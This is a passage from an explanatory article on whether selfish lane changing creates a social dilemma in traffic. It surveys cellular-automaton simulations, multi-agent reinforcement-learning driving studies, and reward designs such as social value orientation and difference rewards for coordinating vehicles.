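With invented figures, if flow is 0.90 when everyone cooperates and 0.85 when everyone defects, η is 0.05/0.90, or about 6 percent.

### Results on a two-lane ring

*Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to a ring road with two lanes of 500 cells each. The ring had no ramps, hills or lane closures, so if traffic flow was lower with all defectors than with all cooperators, the difference had to come from the lane changes.

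In Kukida's thesis, a defector wants to change lanes if, at current speeds, it would catch up with the car ahead within one step but would not catch up with the car ahead in the other lane. It moves over if the cell beside it is free and the car behind in the new lane won't run into it within one step. Defectors therefore change lanes only to avoid braking, and they ignore any braking they cause as long as it prevents a collision. All cars have the same top speed. Kukida ran 100 simulations for each density and share of cooperators, with the cars starting in random positions.

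The table lists the eight densities that Tanimoto and colleagues report and the range over which Kukida found the same kind of game. The second column is a rough conversion that treats a full lane as 140 vehicles per kilometre, the jam density that Maerivoet and De Moor give.

| Density | Vehicles per km of lane | Range with the same game | Flow is highest when | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
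| 0.1 | 14 | up to 0.128 | the share of cooperators makes no difference | Neutral |
| 0.141 | 20 | 0.129–0.148 | everyone defects | No dilemma |
| 0.155 | 22 | 0.149–0.159 | everyone cooperates, by a small margin | Weak prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.179 | 25 | 0.160–0.181 | everyone defects | No dilemma |
| 0.194 | 27 | 0.182–0.202 | about 80 percent cooperate | Variant of the prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.211 | 30 | 0.203–0.234 | everyone cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma |
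| 0.244 | 34 | 0.235–0.40 | about 10 percent cooperate | Mild variant, close to no dilemma |
| 0.6 | 84 | 0.41–0.94 | everyone defects | No dilemma |

Defectors were faster than cooperators at every density above the neutral range. A selfish driver would therefore change lanes at all of these densities, although doing so lowers the flow at only some of them. The full prisoner's dilemma occurs between about 21 and 33 vehicles per kilometre, though not at every density in between. This range includes the critical density of about 25 vehicles per kilometre on a real motorway.

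The dilemma on the ring is moderate even at its strongest. The scale on the researchers' graph of η ends at 0.1, so selfish lane changing reduced the flow by less than 10 percent at any density.

### Why the dilemma is strongest near metastable flow

In free flow, nearly every car is already at top speed. A defector seldom catches up with another car, so it drives much like a cooperator. At slightly higher densities, a car ahead occasionally slows down at random, and a defector can pass it without braking. The other lane still has enough room that passing improves overall traffic flow.

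Tanimoto and colleagues found a metastable branch of high flow near the peak of the curve when all drivers on the ring were cooperators, but not when all were defectors. Drivers have a strong incentive to change lanes at these densities because other cars surround them and any slowdown ahead makes them slow down too. But each lane change may force a follower to brake, and cars that stop are slow to start again, which keeps the jam going. The loss of flow is large because traffic falls from the metastable branch to the jammed one.

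In a heavy jam, a lane change has no fast flow to disturb. Small gaps open between the queuing cars, and a defector that moves into one gets ahead by using space that would otherwise stay empty, so total flow also rises a little.

There is little evidence from real roads on this point. Kukida filmed a two-lane stretch of urban expressway in Fukuoka over several days in 2012 and found frequent lane changes just below the density at which speeds dropped. This fits the idea that drivers try hardest to keep their speed just before congestion sets in. However, the footage captured only a small number of lane changes, and there was no comparable traffic without them.

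### Two kinds of traffic at the same density

Lane changing is good for everyone at a density of 0.179, between two densities where it is harmful, so the dilemma does not cover one continuous band. Kukida attributes much of this irregularity to averaging over 100 runs. At the same density, some runs settle into fast, metastable flow and others into a jam, depending on where the cars start, and the average mixes the two.

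At a density of 0.211 with only cooperators, the runs fell into three groups with different flow levels. Kukida then took a starting position from each group and repeated the run with every share of cooperators. The two high-flow groups gave a prisoner's dilemma, because lane changes set off jams in traffic that would otherwise have kept moving. The low-flow group had started with a jam that persisted without lane changes, and some lane changing raised the flow. At 0.244, too, only the high-flow runs were a prisoner's dilemma.

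At a density of 0.194, even a few lane changes could start or clear a jam. When a tenth of the drivers were defectors, some runs that had been smooth became jammed, while some that had been jammed cleared up. Averaging over these runs probably explains why flow at this density was highest with a minority of defectors. Jams left over from the starting positions also explain the result at 0.179. Without lane changes, they never dissolved, which lowered the average flow for cooperators.

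Whether a lane change is harmful therefore depends on both the density and whether traffic is still flowing smoothly. Real cars on the Nagoya ring could likewise either flow or jam at the same density. At 30 vehicles per kilometre, a driver would help traffic by staying in lane while it moves freely, and by moving over once a queue has formed in one lane.

### Why the researchers used a ring

The ring replaced an earlier open-road model from *Traffic flow analysis on whether lane-change brings a social dilemma* (Kukida, Tanimoto and Hagishima, 2011), in which cars entered at one end and left at the other, with separate probabilities for entry and exit. When cars entered and left easily, flow was high and there was a prisoner's dilemma. When the exit was more restricted, stop-and-go waves formed, and lane changes increased the flow by filling gaps. In very light traffic and in severe jams,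 the share of cooperators hardly affected the flow.

An exit that lets cars out only some of the time is itself a bottleneck, so the open road could not isolate the effect of lane changes. In the supposed prisoner's dilemma on this road, both groups had their highest average speed when everyone defected and their lowest when everyone cooperated, even though cooperation let more cars through. Kukida and colleagues regard this as a side effect of using speed as the payoff, but it means that drivers already on the road would not want everyone to cooperate. A ring avoids this problem because the number of cars is constant, so flow and average speed rise and fall together.

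### Lane closures and drivers who block others

The first work in this series concerned a road that narrows from two lanes to one. *Dilemma game structure hidden in traffic flow at a bottleneck* (Nakata, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2010) built on a 2009 study led by Yamauchi. Cooperators always drive in the lane that stays open, while defectors take whichever lane is emptier and cut in just before the closure. In metastable and high-density traffic, this late merging worsens the jam and creates a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers suggest that drivers in the open lane could solve it by refusing to let late mergers in.

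On a road without a closure, refusing to let others in can be the selfish choice. In *Complex traffic flow that allows lane-changing and hampering intrinsically contains social-dilemma structures*, Iwamura and Tanimoto gave each driver two fixed habits: whether they ever change lanes, and whether they speed up to close the gap or slow down to open it when a car close ahead in the next lane signals.

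At a density of 0.22, near metastable flow, total flow was highest when everyone stayed in lane and closed gaps. Selfish drivers instead ended up with a mixture of strategies, as in a game of chicken, where the best choice depends on what others do. In denser traffic, the selfish equilibrium was for everyone to stay in lane and block, which produced the lowest flow of any combination of strategies. Blockers gained speed but prevented lane changes that would have spread the cars more evenly over the two lanes.

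This result is compatible with the ring study, which found no dilemma in dense traffic, because lane changes are useful there in both models. In the ring study, drivers could not block lane changes, so selfish drivers made them and everyone benefited. When drivers can block, selfishness leads to too few lane changes instead of too many. The driver who never changes lanes, classed as a cooperator in the ring study, causes the harm in the model with blocking.

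### Dangerous driving and tailgating

In *Dangerous drivers foster social dilemma structures hidden behind a traffic flow* (Tanimoto, Fujiki and colleagues, 2014), cooperators can change lanes too, but they obey the rules on lane changing and speed, while defectors break both to get ahead. Prisoner's dilemmas and near variants again appeared in metastable and high-density traffic, so the dilemma doesn't depend on comparing lane changers with drivers who never change lanes. But because the defectors also speed, the loss of flow in this model does not measure the effect of lane changing alone.

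*A dilemma study of the traffic flow system* (Sueyoshi, Hossain and Tanimoto, 2025) examined drivers who tailgate. Defectors drive up close behind another car to pressure its driver into moving aside, and a new lane-changing rule determines how the car in front responds. A lane change may therefore benefit the driver behind more than the driver who makes it. The simulations covered four ways of defining cooperators and defectors, and produced prisoner's dilemmas and near variants of differing strength. The study measured their strength by the social efficiency deficit, which *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* defines as what a participant could gain if everyone moved from the selfish equilibrium to the social optimum. This deficit serves much the same purpose as η.

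### Overtaking on a single lane

Simão and Wardil also found a dilemma in a different model, but under narrower conditions. They simulated a single-lane ring to represent a country road with almost no oncoming traffic. Cooperators follow the Nagel-Schreckenberg rules. Defectors overtake one or more cars whenever they are fast enough to reach a free cell ahead of those cars.

With no random slowing, the flow can be calculated by hand. At densities between 1/9 and 1/3, traffic made up entirely of defectors settles into a repeating pattern in which a car overtakes, moves in close in front of another and forces it to brake. The flow is then about 0.504 × density + 0.499. At a density of 1/6, the flow is 0.58, compared with 0.83 for cooperators, a loss of 30 percent. This loss is an extreme case, because even a single cooperator eventually breaks up the pattern and restores the normal flow.

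When cars slowed at random, the result depended on how often they did so. At a density of 0.18 and p = 0.05, defectors were always faster than cooperators, but average speed was highest when everyone cooperated. At p = 0.2, defectors were still faster, and average speed was highest when everyone defected. Simão and Wardil attribute the difference to how far braking spreads. When random slowing is rare, cars move in close step and one car braking abruptly affects many behind it, whereas when random slowing is frequent, the disturbance dies out among the nearest cars. Even when every driver defected, at most 2.6 percent of the cars overtook in any one time step.

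In a more realistic model, where drivers anticipate the movement of the car ahead and react to its brake lights, the dilemma appeared only when cars accelerated in small enough increments. With smaller increments, a car that had braked for an overtaking car took longer to regain its speed. The voids that form after a lane change have a similar cause.

### Simplified motion

This finding suggests that the ring study may understate the harm near metastable flow. If a cell is about 7 metres long and a step lasts one second, the top speed of 5 is a reasonable 126 km/h. But a car that speeds up by one cell per step each second accelerates at 7 metres per second squared, several times as fast as the cars in the earlier examples of voids, so voids close far too soon. The slow-start rule partly corrects this, but only for cars that have stopped.

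Other simplifications have the opposite effect. Drivers in the ring study brake at random with a probability of only 0.1 percent when the gap ahead is 15 cells or more, and 1 or 2 percent at shorter gaps unless they are closing in on the car ahead. Simão and Wardil found a dilemma in this kind of orderly traffic, and more erratic drivers might weaken or remove it. Giving all the cars the same top speed also makes staying in lane look better than it is on a real motorway, where a driver who never changes lanes may be stuck behind a slow lorry.

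### Fixed strategies

Drivers in the ring study keep the same strategy for the whole run, so the researchers infer the selfish equilibrium from the difference in speed between the two groups. This can misjudge what a single driver gains by switching. If one of 211 cooperators in metastable flow starts to change lanes and sets off a jam, it may be faster than the other 210 but slower than before, because on a ring it keeps running into the jam it caused. Universal cooperation may therefore also be stable in such cases, which the published comparisons do not rule out. On an ordinary road, the temptation to defect is stronger because a driver who sets off a jam usually leaves it behind.

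Cooperation can persist among drivers who are free to change their behaviour. Paissan and Abramson (2013), in *Imitation dynamics in a game of traffic*, simulated a city grid in which drivers at intersections either cooperate by giving way to the right or ignore the rule. Drivers tended to copy the behaviour they met most often, regardless of how much it benefited them. About 56 percent ended up cooperating, whatever the starting mix. Adding a core of drivers who always obeyed the rule raised average speed further, mostly at intermediate densities.

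The study has limited bearing on lane changing. Its cooperators were faster than its defectors at every density, because two defectors who met collided and lost 100 time steps, while a driver who gave way needed only 2 steps to cross. With that penalty, obeying the rule is already in a driver's own interest, but a lane changer on the two-lane ring faces no comparable penalty.

In the two-lane model in *Traffic Games* (Cortés-Berrueco, Gershenson and Stephens, 2016), each driver has a probability of cooperating, which means changing lanes cautiously. After each encounter, that probability rises or falls according to whether the driver's chosen behaviour gained or lost speed. *Traffic Games* concludes that such interactions can improve mobility. Drivers who adjust in this way are closer to a learned policy than drivers with a fixed strategy, although they only change the odds of choosing between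 two predefined behaviours.

### Cooperation as never changing lanes

The ring study defines cooperation crudely, because drivers can't decide case by case whether to change lanes. Defectors change lanes whenever they can gain by it, and cooperators never do. Yet in several of the ring results, flow was highest with some lane changing. The model assigned defectors at random, so some of their moves cleared up jams and others started them. Drivers who changed lanes only when it would clear up a jam would probably achieve a higher flow than any mixture of the two fixed types. If so, η understates how far selfish driving falls short of the best possible flow, and there may still be room to improve flow at densities listed as "no dilemma" in the table.

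*Improvement of traffic flux with introduction of a new lane-change protocol* (Tanimoto and An, 2019) presents a rule that takes into account the density over the next 50 metres before a driver attempts a lane change, intended to avoid pointless changes. Researchers have also extended the approach to roads shared with automated vehicles, and *Social dilemma structure hidden behind traffic flow with route selection* (Tanimoto and Nakamura, 2016) extends it to drivers who use traffic information to choose routes.

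## What happens when learned policies maximise their own speed

Unlike the simulated drivers on the two-lane ring, a vehicle that learns can treat each gap differently, so in principle it could avoid the lane changes that delay others most. Whether it does depends on what its training rewards.

### Why independent learners ignore the cost to others

The simplest way to train many vehicles together is independent learning, in which each vehicle treats the others as part of its environment. Each one updates its estimates of Q with the formula from the first section, using only its own reward. If a lane change makes ten cars brake, those ten receive lower rewards and adjust their estimates, but those losses don't affect the estimates of the car that changed lanes.

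In the earlier payoff table for two drivers, a lane change saves the driver who makes it 4 seconds and delays the other by 6. Suppose that both drivers are independent learners who begin by choosing at random. Against someone who changes lanes half the time, changing gains a learner 1 second on average and staying loses 3, so both learn to change. Once both always change, each loses 2 seconds per encounter but would lose 6 by staying. Changing is 4 seconds better for each learner at every stage of training, yet their average loss doubles from 1 second per encounter at the start to 2 at the end.

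Two learners that both change lanes are unlikely to stop doing so through trial and error. Learners usually choose some actions at random, say in a tenth of their decisions. With two actions to choose from, each then stays in lane 5 percent of the time, and both do so in only one encounter in 400. When one learner tries staying in lane, the other changes lanes 19 times out of 20, and the learner that stayed loses 6 seconds.

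The other vehicles' changing policies add to the difficulty. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, note that an independent learner does not account for how the others learn and treats them only as part of a changing environment. Such programs update their estimates from stored experience. If the other vehicles have since changed their policies, some of that experience no longer matches current traffic, so the program has to keep replacing old experience with new.

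Sharing a neural network between vehicles, as Chen and colleagues' cars do, does not make the policy account for harm to other vehicles, because training still matches each action with the reward of the vehicle that took it.

### Sequential social dilemmas

A payoff table treats cooperation as a single choice. A real driver makes many small choices a minute, and most of them are neither cooperative nor selfish on their own. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the two labels to whole policies, and call a game a sequential social dilemma if it passes the following test:

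1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy does something aggressive.
2. Class policies below a lower threshold as cooperative and those above an upper threshold as defecting. Policies in between belong to neither group.
3. Let policies from the two groups play each other, and record the long-term reward that each player collects.
4. Put the results in a two-by-two table and check it against the usual conditions for a social dilemma, the same ones that the study of Waymo data applied to single lane changes.

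For lane changing, a suitable measure might be the number of times per kilometre that a policy makes a follower brake.

In Gathering, one of two games that Leibo and colleagues built, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hitting the opponent earns no reward, but removing them leaves all the apples to the remaining player. The researchers trained independent learners for 40 million steps under different settings. The players learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or removed players stayed out for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. When the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

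Road space is also plentiful at low densities and scarce near the peak of the flow curve, so the Gathering results suggest that learned drivers would become more aggressive as traffic fills up. The comparison is limited because a payoff table alone does not predict what learners will do. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Both games produced the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, yet Leibo and colleagues found a factor that encouraged cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other. The ring study found a prisoner's dilemma at about 30 vehicles per kilometre, but vehicles learning to drive at that density could end up anywhere between the two fixed types.

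The test also works for more than two players. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of such games for testing learning methods, compares a cooperator's average reward with a defector's for each possible number of other players who cooperate. Kukida made much the same comparison on the ring by varying the share of cooperators.

### DeepTraffic

In early 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released DeepTraffic, a browser-based motorway simulation, as a project for a course on self-driving cars. *DeepTraffic* (Fridman, Jenik and Terwilliger, 2018) reports that about 7,000 students had submitted more than 13,000 trained networks.

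The simulated road has seven lanes and 20 cars, with a speed limit of 80 miles per hour. In a grid covering the road, each occupied cell contains its car's speed, and each empty cell contains a higher number to show that a car could go faster there. The network controlling the learned car receives part of this grid as input, and competition entrants could choose how far that part extended ahead, behind and to each side. Every 30 frames, about the time a lane change takes, the car speeds up, slows down, moves left, moves right or does nothing. A separate safety system blocks any action that would cause a crash. The network learns from a reward for speed, and its competition score was the car's average speed.

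The best entries averaged just over 76 miles per hour, whereas traffic averaged 51.7 when the car moved by the same rules as all the others. Fridman and colleagues also found that the faster the learned car went, the faster the other cars went on average, and summarised this as "Greedy is Good for All". A later version of the paper omits this finding from its conclusion.

The result is weak evidence about human traffic, because the other 19 cars pick their actions at random, with some bias towards realistic patterns. A car that plans its way round clusters probably obstructs traffic less than the random driver it replaces. The experiment also had only one such car, and Fridman and colleagues left the effect of several greedy cars to future work.

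In *Transfer Learning versus Multi-agent Learning regarding Distributed Decision-Making in Highway Traffic*, Schutera, Goby and colleagues (2018) let one network drive between 1 and 11 of 20 cars. They trained it in two ways. In the first, they trained the network to drive a single car, then copied it to the other learned cars. In the second, all the learned cars trained together, with a reward that depended on their joint average speed.

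With either method, average speed dropped when the network went from driving one car to driving several. Schutera and colleagues think this is probably because they had tuned the network's settings for a single car. After that, speed tended to rise by 0.34 miles per hour with each learned car added for the copied network, and by 0.38 for the jointly trained one. The cars ran into congestion more often as their number grew, but most of the additional incidents involved only slight braking. The number of times a car was completely boxed in stayed around 50.

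These results show no tragedy of the commons, even with selfish networks in more than half the cars. But Schutera and colleagues measured only the speed of the learned cars, so the other cars may have slowed down. Each learned car also replaced one that moved at random. The experiment therefore shows that selfish learners can drive faster among each other than among erratic drivers, which is a much weaker claim than that they are good for traffic.

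### Selfish cars on a simulated freeway

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, used more realistic traffic. They trained a policy for a three-lane freeway in SUMO, an established simulator that models each vehicle individually. The automated car senses its own lane and the two beside it, from 60 metres behind to 100 metres ahead, as a grid of tiles, each one metre long. Once a second it chooses one of seven actions: change lanes left or right, speed up or slow down by 1 or 2 metres per second, or keep its lane and speed.

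The reward is a sum of penalties:

R = − (closeness to vehicles in the same lane) − 0.5 × (v − v_d)² − 20 × (number of vehicles dangerously close) − 0.01 × (change in speed)² − 0.01 × (1 if the car changes lane, otherwise 0)

Here v is the car's speed and v_d its target speed, which was 21 metres per second. A car stuck at 16 metres per second loses 0.5 × 5² = 12.5 points every second, as much as it would lose from 1,250 lane changes. The driver behind affects the reward only as a collision risk. If that driver has to brake but keeps a safe distance, the automated car receives no penalty.

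In traffic where the slower drivers wanted to do 16 metres per second and the faster ones 25, the car using the policy averaged 19.9, 8 percent faster than with SUMO's own driving rules. The advantage was 12 percent when the other drivers were less precise. The network on its own caused a collision in 2 to 4 percent of these runs, but there were no collisions after the researchers added fixed safety rules.

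Makantasis and colleagues then used the policy in a growing share of the cars. The automated cars still had a desired speed of 21 metres per second, while all the manual cars had a desired speed of 16 and made no cooperative lane changes. For each share, they ran 100 two-minute simulations and averaged the speed of all vehicles. The gains in the last column of the table are recalculated from those average speeds.

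| Automated cars | Average speed (m/s) | Published gain | Gain calculated from the speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.32 | – | – |
| 5% | 15.41 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 16.11 | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 15.91 | 1.3% | 3.9% |

The 1.3 percent gain published in the last row of the table is wrong. It may have come from the drop in speed between 10 and 20 percent automated cars, which is close to 1.3 percent. The highest share of automated cars is also uncertain, because the description of the experiment gives 15 percent and the table gives 20.

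Makantasis and colleagues conclude that many selfish vehicles together have a negative effect on traffic flow, but their figures show a smaller benefit rather than a loss. Average speed was lower at the highest share of automated cars than at 10 percent, though still higher than with none.

Even the benefit is hard to interpret, because replacing cars that have a desired speed of 16 metres per second with cars that have a desired speed of 21 raises the average by itself. If the manual cars had stayed at 15.32 and the automated ones had all reached 21, the average would have been 15.89 at a share of 10 percent. The actual average was higher, so the manual cars probably sped up a little too, unless the difference is due to chance. At 20 percent, the same calculation gives 16.46, but the actual average was 15.91, so at least one group was slower than assumed. Makantasis and colleagues do not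 report the two groups separately. If the automated cars averaged 20 metres per second, the manual ones averaged 14.9, which left human drivers worse off than before. If the automated cars averaged only 18.3, the manual ones were as fast as before.

Average speed is also an imperfect substitute for flow. On an open road without a queue, as many vehicles pass per hour as enter, and faster traffic is only more spread out. The researchers attribute the decline to automated cars competing for room to manoeuvre, which is plausible, but they give no counts of lane changes to support it. One of their safety rules forbids a car to enter a lane if the next vehicle behind it there is moving faster. They do not say whether the rule applied in this experiment. If it did, it would have prevented many of the lane changes that leave the longest voids.

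### From benefit to harm as selfish vehicles multiply

*Ego-efficient lane changes of connected and automated vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence of a reversal. An ego-efficient lane change serves only the vehicle making it, within the limits of safety. The researchers argue that automated vehicles will have to rely on such changes to travel faster than human drivers in heavy traffic, because accelerating does not help when there is a car directly in front.

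They used reinforcement learning in a traffic simulation to develop a lane-changing strategy of this kind, then increased the share of vehicles using it (the penetration rate). The strategy benefited both the automated vehicles and traffic as a whole only while fewer than half the vehicles used it. *A Q-learning foresighted approach to ego-efficient lane changes* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, reported a limit of 60 percent in a simulation of a real freeway with real traffic demand. The limit evidently depends on the set-up, so neither figure is likely to hold for every road.

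An invented example shows how the same behaviour can help traffic when few cars are automated and harm it when many are. Suppose there are 1,000 cars, and each automated one makes a lane change that saves it 4 seconds. Each lane change also delays other traffic by 8 seconds multiplied by the automated share, because the delay grows as more cars compete for the same gaps.

| Automated share | Saved by each lane change | Delay to others from each | Total effect |
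|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 s | 0.8 s | 320 s saved |
| 25% | 4 s | 2 s | 500 s saved |
| 50% | 4 s | 4 s | 0 |
| 80% | 4 s | 6.4 s | 1,920 s lost |

The benefit is largest at 25 percent, well before the lane changes start to do harm. In this example, a study that stopped at 40 percent would find a shrinking benefit, as Makantasis and colleagues did, and one that continued to 80 percent would find a loss. The two sets of simulations may therefore cover different parts of the same curve, but their roads, policies and traffic differ too much to be sure.

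Wang and colleagues also found that, with a suitable constraint on the incentive to change lanes, the strategy benefited traffic as a whole at every penetration rate. In a rule like MOBIL, a higher threshold would be one such constraint. The result suggests that much of the harm came from lane changes a vehicle could give up, and that banning all selfish lane changes would be unnecessary. They describe the unconstrained outcome as consistent with a tragedy of the commons, and conclude that automated vehicles may need top-down coordination to benefit other road users.

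### A parallel case in route choice

Selfish learners can also do harm where there is no conflict of interest to begin with. The clearest example is about route choice, so it is a parallel to lane changing, not direct evidence. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 commuters who choose every day between a short road on which they must give way and a longer one on which they have priority.

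The network has two user optima, states in which even a selfish driver has no reason to switch roads alone. If everyone takes the short road, there is no priority traffic to wait for, and the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the longer road, the average is 65.9 seconds. The first state is also the system optimum.

The researchers started from this best state and replaced some human drivers with automated cars that learned from their own travel times. A single automated car soon learned to take the short road like everyone else, whichever learning method it used. When ten cars learned at once, the result depended on the method. The table gives average travel times in seconds for the three methods in which each car learns independently.

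| | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | – | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Independent PPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| Independent Q-learning | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Independent soft actor-critic | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.8 |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which keeps each change to the policy small, settled on the right road after long training. Q-learning and soft actor-critic, which reuse old experience, were still switching between the roads after 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. Under these two methods, as few as four automated cars caused problems. The average trip became about 30 percent longer, and the automated cars did no better than the human drivers they delayed.

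Selfish incentives cannot explain the loss, because the best state was stable and already in place. The loss came from the cars learning at the same time. Each car occasionally tried the longer road, which changed the travel times the others were learning from. Two of the methods that failed, VDN and QMIX, train the cars as a team, so selfishness was not necessary for the loss.

Traffic was worse when the human drivers could also switch roads in response. Even with cars trained with PPO, the system drifted towards the slower state, and the average trip took 70.1 seconds. Psarou and colleagues warn that cars learning their routes on real streets would impose such delays on everyone else throughout training. Training in a simulator would avoid this, but they argue that no current model of human route choice is accurate enough.

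In lane changing too, a poor result in a simulation with many learners may mean that selfish driving is worse for traffic, or only that the training failed. One way to tell is to check whether any single vehicle could still do better by departing from its trained policy. If one could, the vehicles have not reached a selfish equilibrium, and their traffic flow is not a fair measure of one.

### Self-play on a large scale

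The largest recent experiments with learned driving use self-play, in which a policy trains in traffic made up of copies of itself. The traffic improves as the policy does. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a simulator for such training, describes this as a curriculum that no one has to design by hand.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians sharing each map. All of them use the same network, but each is rewarded only for reaching its own destination and penalised for colliding, running red lights or accelerating too hard. The weights on these terms are randomised for each road user, so some behave cautiously and others aggressively, and none can see the others' weights. This is independent learning with a shared network,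 on a far larger scale than in the lane-changing studies.

The policy nevertheless learned some behaviour that looks cooperative. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues observed vehicles taking turns where lanes merge and working their way out of gridlock, although the reward included no term for either. Taking turns can serve a driver's own interest, because a driver who refuses to give way risks a collision and may end up stuck. A driver gains no similar benefit from forgoing a lane change that would delay a vehicle somewhere behind by two seconds.

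The study's main results are scores on three driving benchmarks and an average of 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents, not total flow. The benchmarks score one vehicle at a time, and two of them, nuPlan and Waymax, use scenes that last 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres. A vehicle could cause a jam in such a scene and still receive a full score, because the queue would form after the test ended. The study's most relevant test of flow is a diagnostic scenario in which an obstruction forces several highway lanes into one, but the researchers use it to track the policy's performance during training, not to compare selfish and coordinated vehicles on the same road.

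Later work has concentrated on other goals. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the method to policies that drive from camera images, and reports that performance rises steadily with more training. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human driving data to make the learned driving more natural. Both studies improve individual driving, but neither shows whether a motorway full of such drivers would carry more or less traffic.

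*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them on real roads. One failure was that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A policy trained only with copies of itself can learn to move into a gap that is safe only if the car behind brakes, because in training that car always did. On a real motorway, the driver behind might close the gap instead, as the blocking drivers in Iwamura and Tanimoto's model do. *SPACeR* (2025) raises a similar concern, that policies which maximise their own reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

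## Coordination through the reward

A selfish learner ignores the delay it causes other vehicles because its reward doesn't include that delay. The most direct remedy is to add it to the reward. Designers can apply a fixed penalty to every lane change, add a bonus for total flow, include a share of the neighbours' rewards, or penalize each action by its estimated harm to everyone else. These rewards differ in how closely they match the actual harm and in how easily a vehicle can learn from them.

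### Reward formulas

The simplest is a penalty for each lane change, as in the reward that Chen and colleagues used:

reward = own speed − α × (1 if the car changes lane, otherwise 0)

The penalty α is the same for every lane change, so its size does not reflect the harm done, but the learning program can immediately link it to the action that incurred it. Such a penalty is one way to constrain the incentive to change lanes. In the study of ego-efficient lane changes, constraining that incentive made the strategy beneficial at every penetration rate.

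A designer can also add the flow of the whole road, q, to each car's reward:

reward = own speed + q

This term depends on the outcome for traffic as a whole, but every car receives the same amount, whether or not it helped.

A third formula mixes a car's own reward with that of other vehicles:

reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × reward of others

The angle φ is the car's social value orientation, a measure that psychologists devised for people. At 0 degrees the car is selfish, at 45 it counts itself and others equally, and at 90 it counts only others. In the earlier example of two drivers, a lane change saves one driver 4 seconds and delays the other by 6. The change increases the first driver's reward as long as 4 cos φ is greater than 6 sin φ, which holds up to about 34 degrees.

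That limit depends on whether the reward of others is a sum or an average. Suppose ten cars are nearby and only one of them loses 6 seconds. Their losses add up to 6 seconds, so with a sum the limit stays at 34 degrees. Their average loss is 0.6 seconds, which raises the limit to about 81 degrees. With an average, a car with an apparently altruistic setting can therefore behave selfishly when it has many neighbours.

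The last formula subtracts the marginal cost of an action:

reward = own reward − delay that the action adds for all other vehicles

In the example this is 4 − 6 = −2, so the car stays in its lane. The designer has no weight to tune. The delay is hard to measure because it depends on how the other vehicles would have fared if the car had acted differently. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses the angle φ to weigh a vehicle's own delay against its marginal cost in an equilibrium model.

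All of these rewards have an advantage over MOBIL's politeness factor, which uses accelerations at a single instant. A learned policy maximises future reward as well, so it can take account of delays that develop later. How much those delays count depends on the discount factor. With one decision per second, a delay 26 seconds from now counts for 6 percent of its size at a discount factor of 0.9 and 77 percent at 0.99. In the earlier example of a void in a full lane, the followers' delay took 26 seconds to exceed the driver's saving, so a policy with the lower discount factor would give it very little weight, even with a reward that included everyone.

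### The credit problem

When all cars receive one shared reward, the reward doesn't show what each car's action contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) points out that an agent whose action changed nothing receives the same reward as one whose action helped.

Suppose that 100 cars are rewarded for keeping their total delay low, and that this total varies at random with a standard deviation of 100 seconds. A lane change that saves its driver 4 seconds but delays the others by a total of 6 raises the total by 2 seconds. To measure that difference to within about a second, the learning program would have to try each action about 20,000 times in similar traffic, while the other 99 cars were changing their policies.

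A shared reward can prevent learning. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, trained groups of 10 to 40 simulated vehicles in five traffic scenes. When every vehicle received the average reward of all vehicles, none reached its destination in any scene. The researchers attribute this to the weak connection between one vehicle's behaviour and the average.

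A difference reward, which is the group's reward minus the reward it would have received without the agent's action, avoids the problem. Other cars' gains and losses that are unrelated to the action appear in both figures and cancel out. A simulator can calculate the difference by saving its state before the action and replaying from there without the action but with the same random events.

Moghaddasi tested difference rewards on simulated wildfires with teams of eight firefighting agents, using the same learning method throughout. The burn score (lower is better) was 26.6 percent with a shared reward and 20.9 percent with the difference reward, which did better in all eight pairs of training runs. Estimating each agent's credit with a neural network instead of replays did no better than the shared reward. Such networks predicted the team's total result well, but their credit estimates for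 individual actions were 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured with replays. Random events can change the total far more than one action does, so a network can predict the total accurately and still be wrong about the action's effect. The same is likely true of a single lane change on a busy motorway.

Replaying lane changes would take a lot of computation. The difference reward in the wildfire study needed only one replayed step. On a motorway, one step might capture the first follower's braking, but it would miss most of the delay from a void. If 100 cars each make a decision every second and each decision needs a 30-second replay, one second of training requires 3,000 seconds of additional simulation.

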